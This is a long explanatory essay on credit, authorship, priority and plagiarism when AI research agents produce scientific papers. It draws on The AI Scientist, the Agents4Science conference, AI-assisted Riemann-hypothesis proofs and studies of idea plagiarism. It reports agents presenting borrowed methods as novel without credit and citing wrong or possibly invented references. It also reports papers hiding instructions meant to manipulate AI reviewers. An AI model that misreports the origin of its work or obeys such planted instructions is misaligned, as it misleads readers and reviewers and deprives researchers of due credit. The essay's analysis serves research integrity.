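# Credit, Attribution and Priority When AI Agents Do Research

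## What scientific credit is, and what an AI research agent does

Scientific credit is the recognition that a research community gives for a contribution. Researchers receive it through authorship, citations, prizes and reputation, and universities and funders weigh it heavily when deciding whom to hire or support. Its customs developed among people, who usually know which papers they have read and which colleague gave them an idea. An AI research agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that carries out several research tasks, such as searching the literature, writing code, running experiments or drafting a paper, with little step-by-step direction. When an agent does the work, the person named on the paper may not know where its ideas came from, and the paper may not show where they came from.

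### Six terms and one example

Suppose that at a lab meeting, a doctoral student hears a colleague describe an unpublished method for removing noise from sensor readings. She has a language model write code for the method, runs it on her own data and publishes a paper that presents the method as new. She is the only author, she cites nobody, and her paper comes out four months before the colleague's.

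Attribution means saying where an idea, result, text or piece of code came from. The student could have done this in one sentence naming the colleague. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as one's own. The student committed idea plagiarism, which means taking a method or idea without copying the wording, so software that looks for matching text would not detect it. Missing attribution is not always plagiarism. A researcher who forgets to cite a well-known software package has failed to attribute it, but no reader will think she wrote it.

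Authorship names a person as one of those responsible for a work. It brings both credit and accountability, which is the duty and ability to answer for the work, correct it and bear the consequences of its faults. If the method turns out to distort the readings, the student has to publish the correction. Whether the colleague should have been a co-author depends on criteria that journals set.

Priority is the standing of having made a discovery first. The colleague had the method first, but the published record favours the student, and the record usually decides who gets priority. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes priority as the credit that goes to whoever publishes an important discovery first. If the student had worked out the method independently, she would not have plagiarised anything and would have a good claim to priority.

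Disclosure means telling readers which AI systems the researchers used and for what. The student had a duty to tell her readers that a model wrote her code. That duty is separate from her duty to acknowledge her colleague, since she could have fully described the model's part and still taken the colleague's method without acknowledgment, or thanked the colleague and hidden the model's part. Credit is the recognition that readers, prize committees and employers then give based on all this information. In the example, they give it to the wrong person, and they couldn't discover the mistake from the paper.

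### Why the first discoverer gets the reward

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of scientific credit in 1957. A scientist who publishes a finding gives it away, because anyone may then use it for free. The only property the scientist keeps, in Merton's words as quoted by Hill and Stein, is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing the result. Since recognition goes to whoever discloses first, it rewards scientists for making knowledge public. A scientist who doesn't publish a result gets no recognition for it, and someone else may publish it first.

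Merton's account explains why discoverers get a reward, but not why a runner-up who finishes a week later should get so little. The philosopher Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, proposed that this priority rule spreads effort across research programmes to society's benefit. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first, and he regards such problems as characteristic of science.

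A made-up example shows how this steering works. Ten equally able teams are working on a problem that one of them is sure to solve, and the first to solve it gets a reputational reward of 100. An eleventh team that joined them would have a one-in-eleven chance of being first, for an expected reward of about 9. A neglected problem with a reward of 20 and an even chance of success has an expected reward of 10 for a team working on it alone, so the eleventh team chooses that problem and society gets an attempt at both. If every team that solved the first problem got 100, the eleventh team would work on that one instead.

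*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) replies that this line of argument rests on strong assumptions about whether first results replicate. In fields where many don't, a successful replication is valuable, and a rule that gives almost no credit for it discourages people from checking results. The objection seems right, and it limits Strevens's defence to fields where first results are usually sound.

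The runner-up does better than the rule suggests. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them, with dates, in a shared database. Hill and Stein used the dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had independently finished the same structure. Losing papers drew 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the two papers' total. Reputation also mattered, since a little-known lab that beat a prominent one received only 46% of the citations. Credit can therefore fail to follow priority even when the dates are clear. Scientists in the same field expected the loser's penalty to be 59%, and presumably they hurry because of the penalty they expect.

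Haste and secrecy are the main drawbacks of the system. Darwin complained that naming species after their first discoverers rewarded "hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025) cite his complaint in *Race to the Bottom* and measure the effect in the same protein database. They compared structures likely to attract many citations (the 90th percentile) with structures likely to attract few (the 10th). Teams finished the promising ones more than two months faster, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The race appears to be the cause, rather than promising proteins being harder, because the link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at 1.5 to 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. On secrecy, 80% of the structural biologists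 who answered their survey said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them.

These figures come from one experimental field in which each question has a single right answer, and they may not carry over to mathematics or machine learning. But the trade-off behind them exists in other fields too. A researcher who waits to publish improves the work but risks another researcher publishing first, and that risk is greater when a rival has an agent that can produce a draft overnight.

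### One run of a research agent

The AI Scientist is a useful example because its builders documented every step. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the preprint that introduced it, reported a cost of about 15 dollars a paper. That version extended a template program that people had written for it, while a later version starts without one. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions.

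A run begins when a person supplies a topic within machine learning. This puts the norm of authorship at risk, because the topic may be the only intellectual contribution of the person later listed first on the paper.

The system then searches academic databases and proposes ideas, each with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. In the template version, the prompt tells the model it is an "ambitious AI PhD student" who hopes to make a significant contribution to the field. Plagiarism can occur at this step because the model was trained on a great deal of published research and may propose a method from one of those papers without crediting it.

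The system then checks for novelty by querying Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work. The template version makes up to ten rounds of queries, refining them as it goes. The check can miss an earlier paper if the index lacks it or if the paper describes the same idea in different terms. The system then presents a known result as a discovery, without acknowledging the earlier discoverer's priority.

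The next step is the code, which the later version writes from scratch, loading public datasets where it needs them. Attribution fails if the program reproduces someone's code or relies on someone's data and the paper does not name them. The experiments then proceed in branches. The system runs several variants of the program in parallel, a model picks the most promising, and the system develops new variants from it. This process continues through a first working prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments and finally ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes. The system stores the plan, code, errors and results of every branch. These files can serve as a provenance record, which lets a reader reconstruct where a result came from. Disclosure depends on this record because the finished paper covers only some of the branches, and a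 reader who doesn't know how many failed, or that a model chose among them, will trust the result too much.

The system writes the paper from its notes, section by section, in a standard conference format. It then searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 more rounds to find works to cite, and writes a justification for each. Because the system chooses these references to fit an existing draft, they are papers that resemble the draft and may not include the ones its idea came from. They can also be wrong. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the system credited the LSTM, a widely used type of neural network, to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997).

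In the last step, a model reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It produces five reviews and merges them into one verdict. The scores cover soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and the reviewer's confidence, but none of them measures whether the paper credits its sources. A draft can therefore pass with all its earlier faults uncorrected. Credit is misassigned once somebody submits such a paper and receives the recognition for it. Lu and colleagues list inflated research credentials and the uncredited reuse of other people's ideas among the dangers of their system.

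They tested the later version by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they reviewed came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported the failure of a technique meant to help neural networks generalise, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had standards for disclosure.

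People often call this the first AI-generated paper to pass peer review, but that description needs qualifying. Although nobody edited the text, the team filtered the system's output at each stage and picked the three submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of papers, and the team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The paper took about 15 hours and $140 to produce, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. In the same article, an outside information scientist said that a mediocre graduate student could get one of three papers accepted at such a venue.

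Agents in late 2026 need much less supporting software than those of 2025 and do much more. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report an experiment at Purdue University in which they gave ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents chose the problems, and an agent with no memory of the work had to review each result. Within weeks, on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers in five fields, 22 of them complete drafts. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked and estimate that a full review would take them months.

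Companies have run agents on a larger scale. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. The model coordinated about sixty other agents and proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from the roughly 42% proven before. In September about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Both results were confirmed in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but this check doesn't show whose ideas went into the proof.

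### The agent, the person who runs it and the company that built it

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, argues that as AI assistance becomes routine, detecting it matters less than settling disclosure, attribution and responsibility. Responsibility could fall on the agent, on the person who runs it or on the company that built it, and sometimes the same party both built and ran the agent. At Purdue, the people running the agents had built neither the models nor the programs that ran them. In the Navier-Stokes case, OpenAI both built and ran the agents. According to the author contributions statement for The AI Scientist, the same researchers coded the system, ran it, read its papers and chose which to submit, but the underlying language models came from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

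Each party can do something that the others cannot. The agent is present at every step, so it is best placed to note a source when it uses one, but it has no career or reputation to lose if it doesn't. The person who runs it decides whether to submit the paper and can answer for it afterwards. Gusev and Bernal Neira question how much this helps when agents outpace their users, writing that someone who cannot check a claim "provides a signature rather than a safeguard". The company shapes how the model behaves through training and can build in search tools and logs, but it will never read most of the papers its customers produce.

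The misplaced LSTM citation shows how a single fault can involve all three. The agent wrote the wrong reference. The builders had required a justification for every citation, and could have added a step to compare each reference with the work it named. The people running the experiment read the papers closely enough to find the error, but they had committed to submitting the text without human changes. A researcher who uses an agent for an ordinary paper has made no such commitment and can correct the reference if somebody checks it.

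## Whether an AI system can be an author

Many journals, in medicine and beyond it, take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

- Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the study, or in collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
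- Drafting: writing the paper, or critically revising its intellectual content.
- Approval: agreeing to the final version before publication.
- Accountability: agreeing to answer for the whole work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity leads to an investigation and an answer.

Someone who meets only some of the authorship criteria belongs in the acknowledgments. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship outright because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Applying the criteria to an agent is still useful because it shows which of them the exclusion depends on.

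The August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function is a good test because the people involved left most of the work to the model. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) names Claude as its only author and describes the work in an appendix. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, ran the session, in which the model launched 23 agents at once, each with a different approach. One of them found an argument that at least half of the zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them. That agent's transcript, Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), shows that it took its instructions from the coordinating model, not a person, and reached the result by a route the instructions had not suggested. Another agent then raised the proportion to two thirds. A person who had done all this would clearly meet the contribution criterion. The model also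 has a good claim on drafting, since Anthropic reports that it volunteered to write up the findings.

Approval is harder, because it means little unless the approver can refuse. When Sumner urged the model to take "a big leap of faith", it refused to report the hypothesis as solved without a proof that survived hostile review. A human co-author who objects can write to the journal, but the model had no way to enforce its refusal. Sumner could have started new sessions until one agreed, or submitted a paper himself.

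An agent can meet part of the accountability criterion. Given the files, a later session could explain a lemma or draft a correction, if someone starts the session and the company still runs the model. But the agent cannot bear the consequences of an error, since it would lose nothing from a retraction. An agent that did most of a study can therefore meet the contribution and drafting criteria, but it can meet the approval criterion only in form, and it fails the accountability criterion.

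### The argument from accountability

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, treat that failure as decisive. Their review, which appeared in Frontiers in Genetics in October, concludes that research agents do not qualify for authorship because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. They also reject the word "scientist" for such systems. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

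1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. Only someone who can be morally responsible can be accountable.
3. AI systems cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot be authors.

The responsibility then falls on the scientists who use the agents. Resnik and colleagues say these scientists must oversee and manage the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns about the research from other scientists and the public.

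The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must lie in the premises. Dead authors are a problem for the claim that an author must be accountable. Scientists sometimes die between doing the work and publishing it, and journals commonly list them anyway, with a note. A dead author cannot approve the final version or answer a reader's letter, so on a literal reading the ICMJE criteria exclude her. Editors include her because she earned the credit, and her surviving co-authors answer for the paper. A defender of the argument can amend the premise to say that an author must have been able to answer for the work while doing it, which would still exclude an AI agent but not the dead scientist. However, the defender then has to accept that after publication the accountability can rest entirely with other people. If so, readers of a paper that lists an agent can still have someone to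 ask, as long as a living person has agreed to answer.

In 2015 the two biggest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. ICMJE expects every author in such a group to take public responsibility for the work and to have full confidence in the accuracy of the others' work. No physicist could have personally checked all the detectors, software and statistics. In practice each answers for a part and trusts colleagues for the rest, so accepted authors already vouch for work they could not reproduce. This precedent supports a human who wants to vouch for an agent's work without following every step, but it doesn't support listing the agent as an author, because readers can question a person about each part of the physics paper.

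The link between accountability and moral responsibility is the weakest part of the argument. Courts fine companies without deciding whether a company has a conscience, and ICMJE itself sends unresolved authorship disputes to the institutions where the work was done. Accountability may require only a party that others can compel to answer for the work and to pay. An agent fails this weaker test too, because it owns nothing and a sanction would not affect it. The argument is stronger with this test because it no longer depends on a theory of moral agency, though the drawback is that companies also pass.

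It is an open question whether AI systems will always lack responsibility. Pennock, one of the three reviewers, had earlier subtitled an article, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, "Why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor". The article describes authorship as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence, more than as writing its text. The coordinating model did something close to this in the August session. When an agent reported the one-half result, it wrote that its "prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three reviewers, each looking for a particular kind of error. After ten independent checks, it concluded that the result was probably true and needed a human number theorist. These are sensible judgments about evidence, better than many human authors make. They show that a model can exercise an author's judgment, but nobody could have held it to account if the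 judgment had been bad. To be accountable, it would need a lasting identity, a record of its errors across papers, and something to lose.

One could accept this argument and still object that it settles little. A journal could separate credit from accountability by listing who did what and naming someone else to answer for the whole paper. Medical editors discussed such schemes in the 1990s. The ICMJE goes part of the way by encouraging journals to publish each person's contribution, for which standard categories exist. However, it notes that these lists leave open how much someone must contribute to be an author.

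Credit informs readers as well as rewarding researchers. If the record shows that a model found the key inequality, a hiring committee will not attribute it to the person who typed the prompt. That is a sufficient reason to record the model's part, even if the rewards that Merton and Strevens described cannot motivate something without a career. The accountability argument, in its more modest form, is a sound reason to keep AI systems out of a role that requires answering for a paper, but not to leave their contribution out of the record.

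### When no human qualifies

The argument assumes that some human can fill the role, which is doubtful in the August case. Sumner posed a problem, encouraged the model and asked whether it could improve on one half, but the problem he posed was the Riemann hypothesis, and the model solved a different one. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, joined after the discovery. They checked the argument, placed it in the literature and took responsibility for communicating it. They could meet the criteria of drafting, approval and accountability, but they contributed to the discovery only if "interpreting data" is stretched to include explaining a finished proof. The model and the three people together satisfy all four criteria, but none of them clearly does so alone, so under a strict reading the paper has no author.

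ICMJE tells research groups that anyone who contributed substantially must have the chance to help with the draft and approve it, so that nobody loses authorship by being excluded from those steps. It has no corresponding provision for people who can answer for a paper but did not do the work. A team in this position will be tempted to describe writing a prompt as "conception" to qualify as authors.

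The August paper leaves a gap in who is responsible for it. The acknowledgments call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", although his name is not on the byline. Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for the paper's communication, while any remaining errors are "the author's", which means the model's. If the theorem had been false, the blame would have fallen on the model, which cannot be held responsible. The gap did little harm here because a computer has checked the proof, but a clinical study has no equivalent safeguard. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where errors or fabricated information cause harm and no human is clearly responsible.

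One of the four ways to fill in the byline of such a paper is to list no author. This would correctly indicate that no human was an author, but it would leave readers with nobody to contact. That might be tolerable for a computer-checked theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's word, but someone would still have to respond if a mathematician wrote to say that the central idea was hers.

A company could be the author. In the Navier-Stokes case, OpenAI presumably holds the logs, and it can pay for a correction. ICMJE allows a group name on a byline but also asks which members take credit and responsibility as authors, so the company would still have to name people. Company authorship suits a company's own research much better than its customers' research. Anthropic cannot answer for a paper that a stranger produced with Claude, and it would be odd for the company to take the credit.

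A human guarantor is the option closest to existing practice. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that teams could appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee AI-assisted contributions and take responsibility for their integrity. This addresses accountability, but if the guarantor is listed as an ordinary author, readers will assume that she made the discovery.

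The remaining option is to list the AI system and name a human guarantor beside it, which is roughly what the August paper did. Readers can then see who did the work and whom to ask about it. The drawback is that "Claude" covers many versions, including the unreleased one used for that paper, and the name would soon appear on thousands of papers linked only by the company that supplied the model.

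The best arrangement seems to be for a human guarantor to accept responsibility for the whole paper, including its correctness and sources, and for the paper to state plainly what the model did. If both are done, it matters much less whether the model is named in the byline or in a list of contributions.

### A conference that required AI authors

The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every submission to have an AI system as first author. Their reason, given in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), was that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI contributed. Humans could be co-authors, and every submission had to include a checklist stating how much of the work was the AI's.

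Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts then assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Most teams used general-purpose models, and only about one accepted paper in six used a specialised research agent.

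The authors stated whether AI had done under 5%, 5–50%, 50–95% or at least 95% of the work at each of four stages (hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing). In 57% of submissions, AI had done most of the work at every stage. People were more involved in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, the kind of work listed first in ICMJE's contribution criterion, than in analysis and writing.

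| Share of papers | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| AI did more than half of the work at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues read the fall from 23.3% to 14.9% as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, but the evidence for this is thin. The lower figure corresponds to about seven accepted papers. Matching the share among submissions would have taken about eleven, and chance could easily produce that difference. The figures are also the submitting authors' own estimates. Because the conference admitted only AI-led work, these authors had a reason to overstate what AI did, although researchers elsewhere have reasons to understate it.

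On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's reviews gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave 4.2. The human experts' scores differed from GPT-5's by 0.9 points on average and from Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the paper's human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. The models were better at finding internal contradictions, such as an abstract and a results section that named different genes as the best predictor. Human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative. An expert quoted by Scimex, a site that collects scientists' comments for journalists, said that AI often drifted from the specific research context to a more general one. These were 2025 models, and today's are considerably stronger.

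In more than half of the submissions, an automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. The organisers rejected both, but they had no way to hold accountable an AI first author that had tried to cheat, and any real sanction would have had to fall on its human co-authors.

Credit also went to the humans rather than to the AI systems listed first in the bylines. The prize listing in Agents4Science's *Conference Recording* (2025) names four people, and no model, for a winning paper on simulated job markets. Bianchi and colleagues state that every accepted paper had an AI as first author, but their report's reference to this paper begins with the first of those four people. If the organisers used the human names, other readers will probably do the same. The checklists were more useful than the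 bylines because they recorded the division of work in a form that other people can study.

### Credit told as a story

A researcher can also divide the credit by describing how the work went. Alpöge did this on 20 November 2026, when he released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. In his announcement, he writes in the first person and credits some steps to himself, some to Claude and some to both. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement.

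The hypothesis amounts to a very tight estimate of how many primes there are below any given number. Mathematicians had long since proved an analogous statement for curves over finite number systems, and the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a very simple argument for it. To bound the number N of points on such a curve, Stepanov's method constructs an auxiliary function that is zero at every one of these points to a high order m (as x³ is zero to order 3 at x = 0). A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each as many times as its order. So N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m, which means that a higher order gives a better bound. Checking the order requires taking derivatives, and the argument had not carried over to the primes because whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

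Alpöge credits himself with the early direction. He had the two of them work on combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding real setting. He describes the next step as joint, saying that the ideas from the simplified setting "led us" to consider chains of theta lifts. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain stood in for one order of vanishing.

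He credits Claude with the step he thinks will most astonish mathematicians, the length of the chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed about √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of about a thousand. He says that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits the formal proof in Lean to both of them. He also includes a competitor in his timeline, which opens on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI.

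This account is far more informative than a byline. It separates choosing the direction from solving the hard technical problems, so a reader can judge how much each was worth. But it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. Alpöge admits that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing the model's own summary. Claude also compiled the timeline, so the model is a source for the history of its own contribution. For the August result, readers can compare the account with a published transcript of the agent that made the first breakthrough.

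Others credited the proof differently based on the same facts. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who certified the code refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate him alone. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own check, titled his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first, and the computer check provides no basis for choosing among these attributions.

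Under the ICMJE criteria, Alpöge is a much stronger candidate for authorship than anyone was in August. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. That guidance meets the contribution criterion. Accountability is less straightforward, because *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he is still absorbing the mathematics and that a version the model wrote in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. He plans to write a proper account once he can simplify the argument.

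He has to answer only for the proof's originality and sources, since Lean has verified that it is correct. If another mathematician recognises her own idea somewhere in those 17 million lines, he will have to find out whether the model's version came from her work, and he may need the model's help to do so.

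## Plagiarism of text, code and ideas by research agents

An agent can take other people's words, code or ideas without crediting them. Copied words are the easiest to detect and probably the smallest part of the problem, because language models reword text easily. Copying code can also breach a licence. Ideas matter most for scientific credit and are the hardest to trace. The main evidence that agents take them is a 2025 study, but the makers of one of the systems it examined dispute its findings.

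### Three ways to copy a paper

Suppose the colleague with the noise-removal method had published it in a paper with the sentence "The filter drops any reading that differs from both neighbours by more than three standard deviations." Verbatim copying puts that sentence into a new paper without quotation marks or a reference. Close paraphrase keeps the content but changes the wording, as in "Our filter removes readings that lie over three standard deviations from the adjacent ones." Idea plagiarism presents the rule itself as the author's own, even if the new paper calls it "neighbour pruning", applies it to heart-rate data and explains it in new words.

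Closely paraphrasing a whole paper used to take almost as much work as writing one. In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* (Times Higher Education), an associate editor describes handling more than 20 manuscripts in recent months that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals, but the text similarity was abnormally low. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) imagines a next step in which an agent is told to read a conference's latest proceedings and combine the results into a new submission.

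It is harder to say where idea plagiarism begins, because every paper uses ideas that it doesn't credit, and nobody expects a reference for the standard deviation. The more specific a borrowed idea is, the stronger the case for citing its source. Removing outliers needs no citation, but a particular rule for choosing them, combined with a particular way of filling the gaps, probably came from a specific source.

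### Licensed code

A language model writes code by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text before it. If many projects have copied the same function, it appears many times in the training data, and the most likely continuation of its first line may be the rest of the original function. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) notes that models can output code copied verbatim or derived from the code they were trained on.

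The surrounding code may make a model more likely to copy. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) examines this risk by giving GPT-4 a class (a bundle of related functions) that matches a licensed open-source project except for one missing function. A code plagiarism detector then compares the model's output with the original. A research agent that extends an existing program is often in a similar position. It can also copy code by downloading a project and reusing parts of it.

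An open-source licence is the copyright owner's permission to reuse code on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as the MIT licence let anyone use, change or sell the code, provided that the copyright notice, which names the author or owner, and the licence text stay with every copy or substantial portion. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer its source code and license the whole program on the same terms. If an agent reproduces a substantial GPL function and the researcher publishes the program under the MIT licence, she has probably dropped the author's notice and granted permissions she had no right to give. She may not know this, because notices usually sit at the top of a file or in a separate one, and a model that reproduces a function from the middle omits them.

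Developers try to prevent this by filtering the training data. For its dataset, The Stack, the BigCode project kept 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code out of more than 102 terabytes collected, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). According to the same survey, automatic licence detection misses some restricted code, and identical snippets can exist under different licences. For example, if somebody pastes a GPL function into a project labelled MIT, a filter based on the project's label will let it through. An earlier study of training datasets, summarised in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, found licence inconsistencies in every dataset it examined.

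Measured rates of copying are low but not negligible. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models and found that even the best produced code that was strikingly similar to existing open-source code 0.88% to 2.01% of the time. Most models also failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code. If a rate of 1% carried over to research, about five of every 500 functions an agent wrote for its experiments would closely match existing code. Researchers can check generated code before publishing with tools such as *CodeGenLink* (2025), which look for its likely origin and licence.

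Complying with a licence and giving academic credit are separate duties. Copyright protects written code but not the algorithm behind it, so an agent that reimplements a published algorithm from scratch generally needs no licence. The paper should still cite the algorithm's inventor. A researcher can also satisfy the MIT licence by keeping the notice in her code repository, yet never tell the paper's readers whose software she used.

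### A search for copied ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. Forty were proposals from an earlier study's agent, which retrieves published papers and then prompts a model for new ideas, with instructions not to copy the retrieved papers or build on them. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist.

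The experts could choose the three documents closest to their own field out of five, and they often spent over an hour on one. They had to presume that the document was plagiarised, search for its sources and score the similarity from 1 to 5:

| Score | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point for point |
| 4 | A significant part of the method comes from two or three earlier papers |
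| 3 | Clear similarity to earlier papers, but no exact match with a small set of them |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly novel |
| 1 | Completely novel |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Including suspected cases, 18 of the 50 documents (36%) reached that level. The researchers then wrote to the source papers' authors, which left 12 confirmed cases (24%). In those 12, the AI system had either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from a few papers, without acknowledging the sources.

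The confirmation step is the study's main strength, because the people who invented a method are best able to recognise it. But they are not neutral, since a researcher who says an AI paper took her method is also claiming that her own work was original and worth taking. The sample is also small. With 12 cases in 50, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

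The published peer reviews and replies show that the first author, who was one of the 13 experts, scored ten published examples of AI research in a pilot and gave six of them a 4 or 5. He then adjusted the scores after checking with the source authors, and these ten documents are included in the 50. If all six kept a 4 or 5 after the check, the other 40 contained six confirmed cases, or 15%. If none did, they contained twelve, or 30%. Either rate would be a serious problem, but 15% is well below the headline figure. One reviewer wanted substantial revisions, partly because experts had chosen their documents and 40 of the 50 came from one agent. The paper later won an award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

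Automated detectors did badly. The plagiarised documents had passed the agents' built-in checks. In a separate experiment, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model deliberately plagiarise known papers. They tested several detection tools and found none adequate, including Turnitin, the text-matching service that many universities use, and OpenScholar, an AI system that searches the scientific literature. They then split detection into two stages, finding the source among all published papers and comparing the two documents, and found that the first stage was the bottleneck.

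A 2026 competition tested that stage on its own. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, imitated a dishonest author who wants a publishable paper with little effort. They had language models merge two to four real papers into one new article, and asked six teams to find the sources of 200 such articles in a collection of 100,000 papers. The best system placed 85% of the true sources among its first ten results. It searched with one sentence of the suspicious article at a time, looking for both shared words and similar meaning. A plain word search over the whole article, which gives more weight to rare words, still found 58%, because technical terms often remain even after heavy paraphrase.

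These numbers are encouraging, but the test was easier than real detection. The organisers had discarded articles whose sources were too hard to trace, and the collection contained every source. A journal editor has to search a far larger literature without knowing whether there is anything to find. The organisers also had a model merge three papers in a single step, without this filtering. Some of the resulting articles kept so little of their sources that Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether they count as plagiarism.

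### Why the experts had to presume plagiarism

The earlier study that supplied the agent, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), reached a much more favorable conclusion. It recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated a shuffled set of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, at about 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ones. A follow-up study found that this advantage narrowed once researchers had carried out the ideas, according to *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

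Both results can be right, because the experts had different tasks. A reviewer who rates novelty mostly asks whether she has seen the idea before. If a model has taken a method from a paper she never read, or has renamed its parts, she can honestly say she hasn't. An expert who presumes plagiarism spends an hour looking for the source. The novelty score therefore depends on what reviewers remember, and few people can remember more than a fraction of a large field.

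Gupta and Pruthi compare their instruction to looking for bugs in a program. People find more bugs when they expect to find some, and anyone can then confirm that a bug is real. The comparison works best for scores of 5, where an expert can compare the two methods step by step. It works less well for scores of 4, because whether a "significant" part of a method was borrowed is a matter of judgment, and an expert who has spent an hour looking for a source may be inclined to conclude that it was.

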